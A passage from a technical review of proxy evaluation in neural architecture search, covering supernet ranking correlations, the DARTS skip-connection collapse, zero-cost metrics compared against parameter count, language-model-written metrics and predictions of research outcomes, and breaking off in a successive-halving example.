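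| Two nodes | 0.60 | 0.41 better | 0.17 better |
| Three nodes | 0.59 | 0.33 worse | no clear difference |
| Four nodes | 0.64 | 0.68 worse | no clear difference |

The correlation did not predict how much the supernet helped the search. The space with four output nodes had a higher rho than the full space, yet the supernet's top pick there was worse than random search. Pourchot and colleagues traced this to a cluster of architectures with a 3×3 convolution in the first position. The supernet overrated the whole cluster, which included a few of the best architectures but was poor on average. In the space with one output node, the supernet overrated architectures with a residual connection, which carries a cell's input directly to its output. The same kind of error helped the search in this case because those architectures were better on average.

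*How Does Weight Sharing Help in Neural Architecture Search?* (Zhang, Zhang and Yang, 2020) compared five search spaces. Wherever the correlation exceeded 0.4, the best of the supernet's top *k* architectures clearly beat the best of *k* random ones. This test is easier than Pourchot's, because random search got the same number of architectures rather than the same total time. The correlation reached 0.7 on NAS-Bench-201. In a space of recurrent language models, it could fall below zero, and the supernet's top architectures could be worse than random ones.

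Longer training did not always help. In the large DARTS space of image networks, the correlation was 0.54 after 64 epochs and fell to about 0.2 with more training. The supernet's average validation performance had converged well, with no sign of overfitting, so someone watching only that number would have missed the drop in correlation.

Zhang and colleagues also found that on NAS-Bench-101, an architecture's parameter count had a correlation of 0.67 with its true accuracy, higher than any of their supernets' rankings. In some cases a supernet's ranking agreed more with model size than with accuracy. A search that uses such a ranking favors large models, which helps only to the extent that large models are better.

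Supernets also overrated particular operations. On NAS-Bench-201, they favored a 3×3 convolution between a cell's input and output, but nearly all the best architectures have a skip connection there, which passes its input on unchanged.

These preferences were much the same whatever the training length, dataset or settings. Different supernets produced similar rankings even when those rankings were wrong. Averaging several supernets would therefore remove little of the error, although it might help in cases like the 32 recurrent cells, where the ranking changed with the random seed. The direction of the size bias also varies. Pourchot and colleagues describe earlier work that found a bias toward small architectures, which are easier to train. That work proposed sampling architectures in proportion to their parameter count, which raised rho in all seven of Pourchot and colleagues' spaces.

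Zhang and colleagues conclude that supernets can find the top tenth of a space but cannot reliably find the best architecture in it. Range restriction explains part of this, but the operation biases probably matter too. On NAS-Bench-201, the supernet did almost no better than random choice among the best eighth of architectures. Among the best 1/128, however, the correlation rose again, to as much as 0.6. They suspect this is because the overrated convolutions were mostly absent from that group.

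### Why a good final network proves little

Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann use an example to show that a researcher cannot tell from final accuracy whether a supernet ranks architectures at random. Suppose that a search space has 30 architectures with accuracies from 87% to 95.3%, and that the supernet's ranking is random. A researcher tries several training settings and reports the best network found, which reaches 93.1%. This looks respectable but is close to the average of the space, and one setting will always appear to outperform the others by chance.

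Detecting the problem requires the true accuracy of many architectures, including ones the search rejected. Ordinary Kendall tau is a noisy measure of this because it falls when a supernet swaps two architectures that are practically equal. Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann therefore define a sparse Kendall tau. They give architectures the same rank if their stand-alone accuracies differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, then compute tau from these ranks. They used 200 architectures, after finding that the measure stabilized at about 150.

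With this change, tau predicted search results better. Across the experiments on NAS-Bench-101, the accuracy of the architectures the search selected had a correlation of 0.29 with ordinary tau and 0.45 with sparse tau. On NAS-Bench-201 the figures were 0.42 and 0.55. In the DARTS space they were only 0.08 and 0.19. The supernet's average accuracy, which many papers report as a sign of quality, predicted search results poorly except on NAS-Bench-201.

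Sparse tau also helped them find a fault in the supernets for NAS-Bench-101, where the width of a layer depends on the architecture. Earlier supernets handled this by using only some of a layer's channels for each candidate. Keeping the widths fixed raised sparse tau from 0.22 to 0.46 and the probability of beating random search from 0.55 to 0.95. The low correlations that Yu, Sciuto and colleagues measured on this benchmark may thus be due as much to how people built supernets as to weight sharing itself. A perfect score was not possible, because even when Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann retrained a small sample of the architectures from scratch in different software, tau with the published results was 0.81.

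### Differentiable search

*DARTS* (2018) introduced a different way to use a supernet. Instead of sampling one operation at a time, the network runs all of them at once and learns how much of each to use. If *x* is the input to a connection and each operation *o* has an adjustable number $\alpha_o$, the output is

$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_o \beta_o\, o(x), \qquad \beta_o = \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}.$$

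The mixing weights $\beta_o$ are positive and add up to 1. With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and 0, they are 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. The output changes smoothly with α, so gradient descent can adjust the architecture just as it adjusts ordinary weights. The search alternates between updating the network weights on training data and updating α on validation data. Strictly, the network weights should fully adapt to each change in α before the next one. DARTS approximates this adaptation with a single gradient step.

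At the end of the search, the program keeps the operations with the largest mixing weights, discards the rest and trains the resulting network from scratch. The proxy is the validation loss of the mixture, while the target is the stand-alone accuracy of the final network, which the search never evaluates.

### The DARTS collapse

In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on four simplified versions of its original search space, labeled S1 to S4. Three were strict subsets of the original and should have been easier to search. The fourth had only two operations, a convolution and one that replaces the signal with random noise, and a search should never select the second.

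| Space | Operations on each connection | Test error, standard DARTS | Test error, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | two, preselected for each connection | 4.66% | 3.05% |
| S2 | 3×3 convolution, skip connection | 4.42% | 3.41% |
| S3 | 3×3 convolution, skip connection, zero | 4.12% | 3.71% |
| S4 | 3×3 convolution, noise | 6.95% | 4.17% |

These figures are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10. In the first three search spaces, DARTS filled its cells almost entirely with skip connections, which have no weights to train. In the fourth, it chose noise for five of the eight operations in a cell. DARTS also did poorly on two other image datasets.

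The supernet's validation error fell and converged in every case, so failed optimization was not the explanation. To track the target, Zela and colleagues stopped the search every five epochs, took DARTS's current choice of architecture, trained it from scratch and tested it. After a certain point, these networks got steadily worse while the supernet's validation error kept falling.

They confirmed this on a fifth space of only 81 architectures, all of which they had trained beforehand. DARTS got close to the best architecture, then moved away from it at around epoch 40. The supernet's validation error did not reflect the change. This is silent divergence, in which the proxy keeps improving while the target stalls or falls, and nothing the search records shows it. Early stopping on validation performance, the usual guard against overfitting, does not work here because the search optimizes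 validation performance.

Choosing the search's own settings by the proxy, the supernet's validation error, can also lead to a worse network. In a sixth search space, for estimating depth from pairs of images, Zela and colleagues varied how strongly the search distorted its training images. The supernet had its lowest validation error, 3.28, at a moderate setting, and the network selected there had a test error of 3.37. At the strongest setting, the supernet had its highest validation error, 7.45, but the selected network had the lowest test error, 2.33.

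The failure was easy to miss on the problem DARTS was developed for. In the original search space on CIFAR-10, a version made more robust by stronger regularization did no better than the standard one (2.95% against 2.91% error). When Zela and colleagues changed only the dataset, to CIFAR-100, the robust version reduced the error from 20.6% to 18.0%. *MIDAS* (2026) reproduced the collapse by running DARTS for 100 search epochs to amplify the instability. The resulting cells were again full of skip connections, while the paper's own variant, which computes mixing weights separately for different inputs, remained stable.

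### Curvature and early stopping

Zela and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the shape of the validation loss. Near a minimum, moving α a distance *d* in the steepest direction raises the loss by about

$$\Delta \mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max} d^2,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to α. A large eigenvalue means a narrow valley. At the end of the search, DARTS jumps from a mixture to a single choice on each connection, which is a large move in α. In a wide valley the loss should change little, but in a narrow one it can rise a lot.

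The measurements fit this account. Across 24 architectures from S1, the largest eigenvalue had a correlation of 0.867 with test error. Runs with low curvature never lost much accuracy in the final jump.

The remedy is to monitor the eigenvalue instead of the loss. The program averages the eigenvalue over a window of five epochs and stops when that average has risen by more than a third within five epochs. It then returns the architecture from before the rise. This rule needs no test data, and it improved the average result in all 12 combinations of search space and dataset (last column of the table above). The improvement varied in size, and the early-stopped runs on S3 differed widely.

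### Disputes over the cause

In later experiments, high curvature and collapse did not always occur together. *Noisy Differentiable Architecture Search* (2020) added random noise during the search on S2 and S3. The eigenvalues still grew, but the architectures from the last epoch were better than those from one of Zela's curvature-based methods. In *DARTS without a Validation Set* (2021), DARTS improved on one benchmark as its eigenvalue rose, while the eigenvalue and performance of a variant, TSE-DARTS, both fell. High curvature therefore seems to be a useful warning sign of collapse in some search spaces, but not a general cause of it. Setting the warning threshold too low also discards good architectures.

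Other researchers blame the skip connection's effect on training. A skip connection next to a convolution forms a residual block, which makes deep networks much easier to train. *Fair DARTS* (2019) calls this an unfair advantage, because the skip connection gets a high mixing weight by working with the convolution, which DARTS then discards. *Regularizing Differentiable Architecture Search with Smooth Activation* (2025) adds that operations without weights need no training, so they give more consistent outputs early in the search and gain larger mixing weights before the convolutions have learned anything.

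In *DARTS-*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea by adding an extra skip connection to every link in the supernet, separate from the competing candidates. They faded it out by the end of the search. Until then, it helped the supernet train whether or not the candidate skip connection was winning. Test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 20.6% to 17.5%. In a search directly on ImageNet, accuracy was 76.2%, against 66.4% for standard DARTS. The method does not monitor curvature or limit the number of skip connections, so the improvement supports their account of the cause.

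Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, argue that large skip weights are what a well-trained supernet should have. In such a network, the successive connections in a cell all refine an estimate of the same ideal output *m\**. The input *x* to a connection is already a good estimate, because it combines the work of earlier operations, while a single convolution's output *o(x)* is farther off. The mixture that best approximates *m\** has

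$$\alpha_{\text{skip}} \propto \operatorname{Var}(o(x) - m^*), \qquad \alpha_{\text{conv}} \propto \operatorname{Var}(x - m^*).$$

As the supernet improves, *x* gets closer to *m\** and the convolution's share shrinks. One test of whether connections estimate the same thing was to swap random pairs of them in a trained supernet. Accuracy fell only from 88% to 81%, whereas swapping layers in VGG, a network without skip connections, reduced it from 93% to 10%.

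On this view, an operation's mixing weight does not measure its importance. On S2, the skip connection had the larger weight on 12 of 14 connections, but the supernet did better with the convolution on half of the 14. Wang and colleagues instead remove one operation at a time and keep the one whose removal reduces the supernet's accuracy most. This lowered the average test error of DARTS from 3.00% to 2.61% without changing the search.

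That result fits the unfair-advantage account well. In both, a mixing weight measures how much an operation helps the mixture, but the final network does not contain the mixture. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that the supernet had simply trained badly, because a better choice was available from the same supernet. In terms of Goodhart's law, this is closer to an extremal failure than to selection noise, because the search moves into a region where the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds.

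### Repairs and the case for weight sharing

Most fixes for sampled supernets try to train candidates more equally. FairNAS runs every operation once on each batch before it updates the weights, which multiplies training time by the number of operations. Yu, Ranftl and Salzmann found that FairNAS raised sparse tau on NAS-Bench-101 consistently but only slightly. *Subnet-Aware Dynamic Supernet Training for Neural Architecture Search* (2025) adapts the learning rate to the complexity of the sampled architecture, since large networks need more training than small ones.

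| Repair | Benchmark and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute normalization averages | NAS-Bench-101, rho | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Average each update over three architectures | NAS-Bench-101, rho | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| FairNAS sampling | NAS-Bench-201, tau | 0.772 | 0.784 |
| FairNAS, with larger networks sampled more often | NAS-Bench-201, tau | 0.784 | 0.811 |
| Learning rate adapted to complexity | NAS-Bench-201, tau | 0.772 | 0.814 |

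The first two rows come from Pourchot and colleagues, and the others come from *Subnet-Aware Dynamic Supernet Training for Neural Architecture Search*. Fixing the normalization averages helped far more than any change to sampling.

Splitting weights reduces interference directly. In Laube and Zell's method, all candidates share weights for most of the training. Each operation then gets a separate copy for every operation that can precede it, and the copies specialize. The method selected better architectures, although tau hardly changed, and it used at most 1.2% more memory. The best time to split on NAS-Bench-201 was around epoch 150, but Laube and Zell could identify it only because they already knew the true accuracies.

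Smaller search spaces can also help, depending on which architectures remain. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues got higher correlations with fewer nodes, but when Zhang and colleagues removed architectures from NAS-Bench-201 at random, they saw no noticeable improvement until only 244 were left. In a favorable case, *Breaking Robustness Barriers in Cognitive Diagnosis* (2026), which searches for models that estimate what students know, found rank correlations close to 1 on one of its measures between supernet and stand-alone results for 50 random architectures.

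*LESS* (2026) divides weight-sharing search into encountering strong architectures and reliably selecting them. Supernets are better at producing a shortlist than at picking the best architecture from it. In Pourchot's experiments, fully training the supernet's ten top-ranked candidates beat random search in five of seven search spaces and was never significantly worse. Using only the top-ranked candidate was significantly worse than random search in two spaces. Given the same time, however, an evolutionary search that trained every candidate from scratch improved on random search more consistently than the supernet did.

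### Shared checkpoints and shared code in research agents

Some agent systems already use supernets. *Agentic neural architecture search for clinical prediction from electronic health records* (2026) pretrains one supernet and fine-tunes each candidate from it. If pretraining takes time $T_{\text{pre}}$ and fine-tuning takes $T_{\text{ft}}$, then *N* candidates take $T_{\text{pre}} + N T_{\text{ft}}$ instead of $N(T_{\text{pre}} + T_{\text{ft}})$. If pretraining takes ten times as long as fine-tuning, 100 candidates would need a tenth of the compute. Before relying on the supernet's scores, the researchers pretrained and fine-tuned 150 architectures per task independently and compared their ranking with the supernet's. The supernet's ranking was informative, to a degree that varied by task.

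An agent can share weights without a supernet by starting every experiment from the same checkpoint. The supernet results suggest that this would favor changes that fit the checkpoint, though they do not test it. A small adjustment keeps everything the model has learned, while a new type of layer starts untrained and may look bad in a short run even if it would perform better with the whole model trained from scratch. Weight-free operations in DARTS had a similar advantage. If agents also saved their results back to the common checkpoint, each experiment would alter the scores of later ones, as in a supernet. Repeating the experiments with new random seeds might not reveal the bias, since Zhang's supernets agreed with each other but were wrong. Retraining a sample of candidates from scratch, as in the clinical study, would be a better check.

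Plain autoresearch avoids this problem because it trains a fresh model for every experiment. But its candidates share code, so an edit's score measures how well the edit works with those accepted before it, much as a mixing weight measures how well an operation works alongside the others. A new optimizer might fail only because the learning rate suits the old one.

This need not cause a collapse like that of DARTS, because autoresearch keeps the whole script it measured, whereas DARTS takes its mixture apart. The risk should be greater when someone applies a single successful edit to a larger model with different code. Wang's selection method suggests testing for that case by removing accepted edits from the final script one at a time and measuring how much each removal hurts performance.

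A shared starting point can also hide that a search failed to improve on it. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model first develops a seed architecture, then a conventional search tries up to 160 variations and fully trains the best eight. The seed is also a candidate, so a search that never beat it would simply return it, with a respectable score. The researchers therefore exclude the seed when they report the full system's result.

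## Metrics computed without training

Zero-cost metrics need no training, whereas a supernet needs hours of it before it can score anything. Each candidate has its own random starting weights, so the candidates cannot interfere with each other. But the metrics have their own biases, and counting a network's weights ranks architectures about as well as most of these metrics do.

### How three of the metrics work

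Two well-known metrics come from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller. SNIP estimates how much each deletion would change the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The gradient $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\theta_i$ is the rate at which the loss changes with the weight $\theta_i$, so setting that weight to zero changes the loss by about the weight times its gradient. For a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2, the change is about 0.1. Abdelfattah, Mehrotra and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Cost Proxies for Lightweight NAS*, turned this into a score for a whole network by adding up the estimates:

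$$S_{\text{SNIP}} = \sum_i \left| \theta_i \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_i} \right|.$$

The hope is that gradients at the start of training show how trainable a network is.

Synflow's designers wanted to avoid layer collapse, in which pruning deletes an entire layer and cuts the network in two. The program replaces every weight with its absolute value, feeds in an input made up of ones, and adds up the outputs to get a total *R*. The score is

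$$S_{\text{synflow}} = \sum_i \theta_i \, \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

SynFlow scores a network without using any data. It multiplies the weights along each path from input to output and adds up the products to get *R*. In a plain network each path uses one weight per layer, so the score equals *R* times the number of layers. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units, one output and all weights at 0.5 has four paths worth 0.25 each, so *R* is 1 and the score is 2. Doubling the hidden units doubles the score to 4, whether or not the larger network would learn better.

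The third metric, from Mellor, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Architecture Search without Training*, measures how differently an untrained network responds to different images. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. For each image, the program writes down a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. If two images get nearly the same code, the network should find it hard to learn to separate them. With $N_A$ units, and $d_H$ as the number of positions in which two codes differ, the program fills a table with one row and one column per image:

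$$K_{ij} = N_A - d_H(c_i, c_j), \qquad s = \log |K|.$$

The score is the logarithm of the table's determinant, which is largest when the codes overlap least. For two images and four units, the determinant is 16 if the codes differ in all four positions, 12 if they differ in two and 0 if they are identical. A 30-second search of NAS-Bench-201 using this activation-overlap score, also known as NASWOT, found a network with 92.81% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

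Replacing the images with random noise had little effect on the scores' general trend. Mellor and colleagues take this as a sign that the score captures a property of the architecture. The result also means the score contains little information about which architecture suits a particular dataset. Ning and colleagues found that most zero-cost metrics rank architectures similarly on random noise and on images.

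### Results across search spaces

Abdelfattah and colleagues measured Spearman's rho between each metric and accuracy after training. The table includes Jacobian covariance, an earlier metric from Mellor's group that also compares responses to different images.

| Search space | SNIP | Synflow | Jacobian covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201 (images) | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| NAS-Bench-101 (images) | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
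| NAS-Bench-NLP (language) | −0.19 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| NAS-Bench-ASR (speech) | −0.01 | 0.38 | −0.38 |

Tests on NAS-Bench-201 alone would have suggested that all three metrics were useful. On the speech benchmark, SNIP scores gave no information about which networks were better, and Jacobian covariance tended to rank worse networks higher. The activation-overlap score correlated positively with network performance in all of Mellor's tests, but its Kendall's tau ranged from 0.61 on NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100 to 0.22 on a set of cells from the AmoebaNet space.

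The largest comparison, *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (Krishnakumar, White and colleagues, 2022), covers 13 metrics on 28 combinations of search space and task. It includes about 1.5 million scores, each taking 2.6 seconds on average to compute. Four of the metrics are simple baselines, including the parameter count (the number of weights) and FLOPs (the number of arithmetic operations needed to process an input).

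The activation-overlap score and FLOPs had the highest correlations across benchmarks, though no metric did well everywhere. Nearly all the metrics worked on NAS-Bench-201, but all did poorly on average on two tasks from another benchmark, reconstructing images and estimating the layout of a room. On FBNet, a search space that researchers have used to build state-of-the-art networks, FLOPs gave the most accurate ranking of 100 random architectures, with a rho of 0.65.

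### Biases and what they contribute

Krishnakumar and colleagues also measured what each metric favors by computing its linear correlation with features such as the ratio of convolutions to pooling operations, which summarize small patches of an image and have no weights. A metric's correlation with a feature is a bias only if it exceeds the feature's own correlation with accuracy, which is in the first row of the table.

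| | Convolutions vs. pooling, NAS-Bench-201 | Active operations, NAS-Bench-201 | Skip connections, DARTS space | Parameters, DARTS space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after training | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Synflow | 0.53 | 0.57 | −0.20 | 0.62 |
| Activation overlap | 0.06 | 0.28 | −0.21 | 0.95 |
| SNIP | 0.37 | −0.04 | −0.28 | 0.50 |
| Size of the weights (L2 norm) | 0.87 | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.99 |

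Synflow's bias toward convolutions was even stronger on NAS-Bench-101, at 0.76. (A caption in the paper attributes that figure to NAS-Bench-201.) Biases also change between search spaces. The activation-overlap score had almost no bias toward convolutions on NAS-Bench-201, but its correlation with them was 0.78 in the DARTS space. All four metrics in the table are biased against skip connections in that space, although networks with more skip connections were slightly more accurate. The DARTS search method has the opposite bias, toward too many skip connections.

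To reduce a bias, Krishnakumar and colleagues divided the score *f* of an architecture *a* by the favored feature *b*, plus a constant *C* that sets the strength of the correction:

$$f'(a) = \frac{f(a)}{b(a) + C}.$$

On NAS-Bench-201 with CIFAR-100, adjusting synflow's bias toward active operations to match that of accuracy raised its correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. Removing the bias entirely lowered the correlation to 0.64. In the DARTS space, removing the activation-overlap score's bias toward convolutions reduced its correlation from 0.49 to 0.03. Removing the bias may have destroyed other information too, but the drop suggests that the score mostly measured the number of convolutions in that space.

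### The parameter-count test

Larger networks are often more accurate, so a metric can correlate with accuracy just by measuring size. Counting weights doesn't require data or running the network, so a metric that ranks architectures no better than the weight count adds little.

Ning and colleagues introduced this comparison to the study of zero-cost metrics. They tested eight metrics on NAS-Bench-201 and in the DARTS space, and only the activation-overlap score beat the parameter count. That score did poorly in two other spaces, where the candidates differ in settings such as depth and width. Synflow did better there. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search*, a 2023 survey, similarly concluded that general-purpose metrics are no better than naive ones such as the parameter count.

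Ning and colleagues also looked at which architectures each metric ranked highest:

- Synflow preferred excessively large networks.
- SNIP preferred networks without skip connections, where gradients grow out of control. Large gradients raise the score even though they make a network harder to train.
- The activation-overlap score preferred shallow networks or small convolutions, which combine information from only a small part of the image. Its overall correlation was relatively good, but it was poor at identifying the top architectures.

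They attribute the first two problems to the metrics' origin in pruning, where scores compare weights within one network. The sum of those scores has no clear meaning when comparing different networks.

Simple arithmetic shows how much of a metric's correlation comes from size. Let *a* be the metric's correlation with accuracy, *b* its correlation with size, and *c* the correlation of size with accuracy. If the relations are linear, the metric's correlation with accuracy among networks of equal size is

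$$\frac{a - bc}{\sqrt{(1-b^2)(1-c^2)}}.$$

Krishnakumar's figures for the activation-overlap score in the DARTS space are *a* = 0.49, *b* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.47, which gives about 0.16, so the score is little more than a parameter count there. The corresponding figures for synflow on NAS-Bench-201, with the number of active operations as the measure of size, are *a* = 0.68, *b* = 0.57 and *c* = 0.35. These give 0.62, so synflow has a clear size bias there but also contains a lot of other information.

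*CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) concluded that no single metric reliably beats parameter count or FLOPs both in search spaces where the wiring varies and in those where the size varies. Capacity metrics do well when size varies but badly when wiring varies, and structural metrics do the reverse. The paper that introduced ZiCo, a metric based on how consistent gradients are across batches, had reported that it consistently beat parameter count. Yang and colleagues found that ZiCo averaged a rho of 0.79 on NAS-Bench-201 but did not sustain that performance when only size varied.

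Their own method combines the rankings of five metrics, one of which is the parameter count. On NAS-Bench-201 the combination reached a rho of 0.93, but in the size-only space it did not beat the parameter count alone. They fixed this by training about 6% of the architectures for a few epochs each, at roughly 1% of the compute needed to fully train the whole space, and using the early results to correct the ranking. Rho was then at least 0.71 in all four image spaces, while every other method they compared fell below 0.71 in at least one. The method remained weak on recurrent language models.

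### Combining metrics

Combining metrics that make different mistakes should cancel some of the errors. Abdelfattah and colleagues took a majority vote of synflow, SNIP and Jacobian covariance on each pair of architectures. On NAS-Bench-201 the vote reached a rho of 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best of the three. Ning and colleagues took a vote of the three metrics that did best in their own tests, and it did no better than the best one alone.

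Averaging metrics helps less when their errors are similar. If two equally good metrics have errors with a correlation of *c*, their average keeps a fraction (1 + *c*)/2 of the error variance, which is half if the errors are independent. *ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) reports that parameter count and FLOPs have a correlation of 0.996 on NAS-Bench-201. Each has a correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy, so their errors must have a correlation of about 0.99. Averaging them therefore removes less than 1% of the error variance, and a vote that included both would in effect count the same metric twice.

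A trained predictor can do better than a vote because it learns from real results which metrics to trust. Krishnakumar and colleagues fully trained 100 random architectures and fitted a model to predict accuracy from a description of the architecture, from the 13 metrics, or from both. They then measured rho on 1,000 other architectures.

| Benchmark | Description only | 13 metrics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
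| NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-100 | 0.640 | 0.907 | 0.908 |
| NAS-Bench-101 | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.718 |
| DARTS space | 0.314 | 0.405 | 0.465 |
| TransNAS-Bench macro, jigsaw puzzles | 0.809 | 0.706 | 0.809 |
| TransNAS-Bench macro, image segmentation | 0.900 | 0.807 | 0.876 |

On NAS-Bench-201, adding the metrics saved about 900 training runs, since the description alone needed 1,000 trained architectures to reach 0.906. This is the benchmark on which nearly every metric works. The gains were smaller on most others, and in the last row the metrics made the predictions slightly worse. The metrics also helped less as training results accumulated. With 1,000 trained architectures in the DARTS space, they raised rho only from 0.678 to 0.705.

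Touayouch and colleagues filter out near-duplicate metrics before fitting their predictor. Their program goes through the 13 metrics from the most to the least correlated with accuracy, and keeps one only if its correlation with every metric already kept is below 0.85. It stops once it has kept six. On CIFAR-10, it kept the parameter count and rejected FLOPs.

They then trained 200 of the 15,625 architectures in NAS-Bench-201, mostly in batches that the predictor chose. These included 52% of the true top 100 on CIFAR-10, whereas a random 200 would include about 1%. Without the filter, the share fell by 11 to 13 percentage points. Krishnakumar and colleagues, by contrast, got their best predictions with all 13 metrics, although those beyond the first six to eight added little. They had 1,000 trained architectures for that test, so their model had more data to sort out redundant inputs.

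The filter uses the accuracy of every architecture in the search space, which a real search would not have. Touayouch and colleagues tested how much this matters by choosing the six metrics on a different dataset. The result changed by at most 5.2 points when the search could train 200 or more architectures.

### Metrics written by language models

Until recently, people designed the formulas that combine metrics, or searched for them within a fixed grammar. *Bi-EZP* (Lai, Lai and Liu, 2026) uses a language model to write them, starting from four existing metrics that include the activation-overlap score and a variant of SNIP.

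1. The language model writes a short Python function that turns the four metrics into one score. The function contains adjustable numbers, and the model gives a permitted range for each.
2. A conventional optimizer tunes these numbers on 800 architectures with known accuracies, to make Kendall's tau as high as possible.
3. The system measures the tuned function's tau on 200 other architectures.
4. Functions with a high tau are more likely to become the parents of new ones, which the language model writes by combining two parents or changing one. The best 20 survive each round.

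After 20 rounds, the system has tried 420 functions and returns the best. The language model receives only the code of the selected parents, without any scores, so only selection pushes the search toward a high tau.

On the NAS-Bench-201 architectures with CIFAR-10, the resulting function has a tau of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for the activation-overlap score and 0.58 for the parameter count. The language model accounted for only part of this improvement. When Lai and colleagues replaced its functions with a fixed formula from earlier work and tuned that, tau was 0.78. In a run they plotted, the best function had a tau of 0.826 on the 200 architectures used for selection. The small gap between that and 0.81 is what we would expect from the optimizer's curse.

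A function selected for high correlation on one benchmark might fit only that benchmark. Lai and colleagues tested this by freezing the function and its numbers and applying them elsewhere. When they transferred it between the three image datasets of NAS-Bench-201, average tau fell only from 0.792 to 0.775. This is an easy test because the architectures stay the same.

A harder test used five sets of architectures with cells from different search spaces. Average tau fell from 0.557 to 0.515.

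| Target space | Parameter count | Function selected on this space | Worst function from another space |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS | 0.493 | 0.621 | 0.528 |
| ENAS | 0.411 | 0.582 | 0.501 |
| PNAS | 0.387 | 0.551 | 0.479 |
| NASNet | 0.289 | 0.519 | 0.454 |
| AmoebaNet | 0.241 | 0.511 | 0.429 |

Even the worst transferred function beat the parameter count in every search space, and few of the hand-designed metrics in the comparison did so. This is good evidence that automatic selection can produce a metric that works on more than one benchmark.

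The five sets are related, however. They all place their cells in the same overall network, and Lai and colleagues did not test transfer from spaces where the wiring varies to the one where only size varies. That is where single metrics fail most dramatically. MeCo, one of the four inputs, has a tau of 0.73 on the NAS-Bench-201 architectures and −0.60 in the size-only space. A function that learned to rely on MeCo in the first space could rank networks backwards in the second. (The parameter count's tau in the size-only space is just 0.19 in Lai's comparison, although Yang and colleagues found it hard to beat there. The two papers probably measured it differently.)

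Transfer results can also be too optimistic if the target space influenced the design. In *TG-NAS*, Qiao, Xu and Huang (2024) trained a predictor on NAS-Bench-101 and applied it to NAS-Bench-201 without retraining. The predictor takes text descriptions of operations as input, so it can handle operations that weren't in its training data. They tried nine ways of encoding the text, which gave taus from 0.29 to 0.57 on NAS-Bench-201, and adopted the best. The average of the nine, 0.42, is a fairer estimate of how well the method would do on a new space. Even the best tau was only about the same as the 0.58 for parameter count in Lai's comparison.

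### Judging research ideas before running them

A research agent can usually propose ideas faster than it can test them, so it could use a language model to pick the ideas that look promising and test only those. Like a zero-cost metric, this judgement takes almost no compute compared with an experiment and uses no information from training.

Wen, Si and colleagues compared such judgements with experimental results in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025). They collected pairs of ideas for the same goal from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The task was to predict which idea had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and connected it to a tool for finding related papers. They then tested this system on 1,585 other pairs, all published after the original GPT-4.1's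 training data ended.

The system chose correctly in 77% of the test pairs. On the language-processing pairs that 25 human experts also judged, it scored 64.4% and the experts scored 48.9%. Models without the special training, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance even with the search tool. These models are from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. The trained system scored 63.6% on unpublished ideas, some of them from an AI system.

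The selection formula gives a rough estimate of how useful these accuracies are. If the test pairs were like random pairs of ideas, an accuracy of 77% would correspond to a tau of 0.54 and a linear correlation of 0.75 between judgement and result. Choosing the best-looking of 100 ideas would then be as good as running about 20 random ones and keeping the best. At 63.6%, the correlation would be 0.41, and the same choice would only match the best of about four. That could still save a lot of compute when an experiment takes days, but it saves less in a loop like autoresearch, where a test takes five minutes.

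These results resemble those for zero-cost metrics in two ways. The judgements became useful after the system had learned from thousands of real results, much as the 13 metrics became more useful to a predictor that had learned from 100 trained architectures. Accuracy was lower on the unpublished ideas, which matter most for an agent, although the two sets may differ in difficulty as well as novelty.

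A judge of research ideas might do well just by preferring the more complicated idea, as long as complicated ideas tend to win. Wen and colleagues checked their system for this and similar shortcuts and found that it did not depend on them. As with the parameter-count test, an agent's developers could check for such shortcuts by comparing the agent's judgements with a trivial rule, such as always choosing the longer proposal, on ideas the agent has already tested.

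## Short training runs

Training each candidate for a few epochs takes more compute than a zero-cost metric, but it shows how the candidate learns. Early scores often put candidates in roughly the right order. Their main bias is toward candidates that learn fast at the start, which may not be the best after full training.

### Successive halving

The simplest version of this proxy is early stopping, here meaning that every candidate trains for the same small number of epochs and the search ranks them by validation accuracy. Successive halving, a method from hyperparameter tuning, gives every candidate a short run, discards the worse half, doubles the training of the rest and repeats. With 16 candidates and a full run of 16 epochs, the schedule is as follows.

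| Round | Candidates still training | Epochs each has completed | Epochs added in this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 8 |

The total is 48 epochs, whereas training all 16 candidates fully would take 256. The drawback is that the first cut removes the most candidates and uses the least information.

Suppose that two of the candidates, A and B, have these accuracies after *t* epochs:

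$$\text{A: } 90 - \frac{40}{t} \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 94 - \frac{60}{t}$$

| Epochs | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
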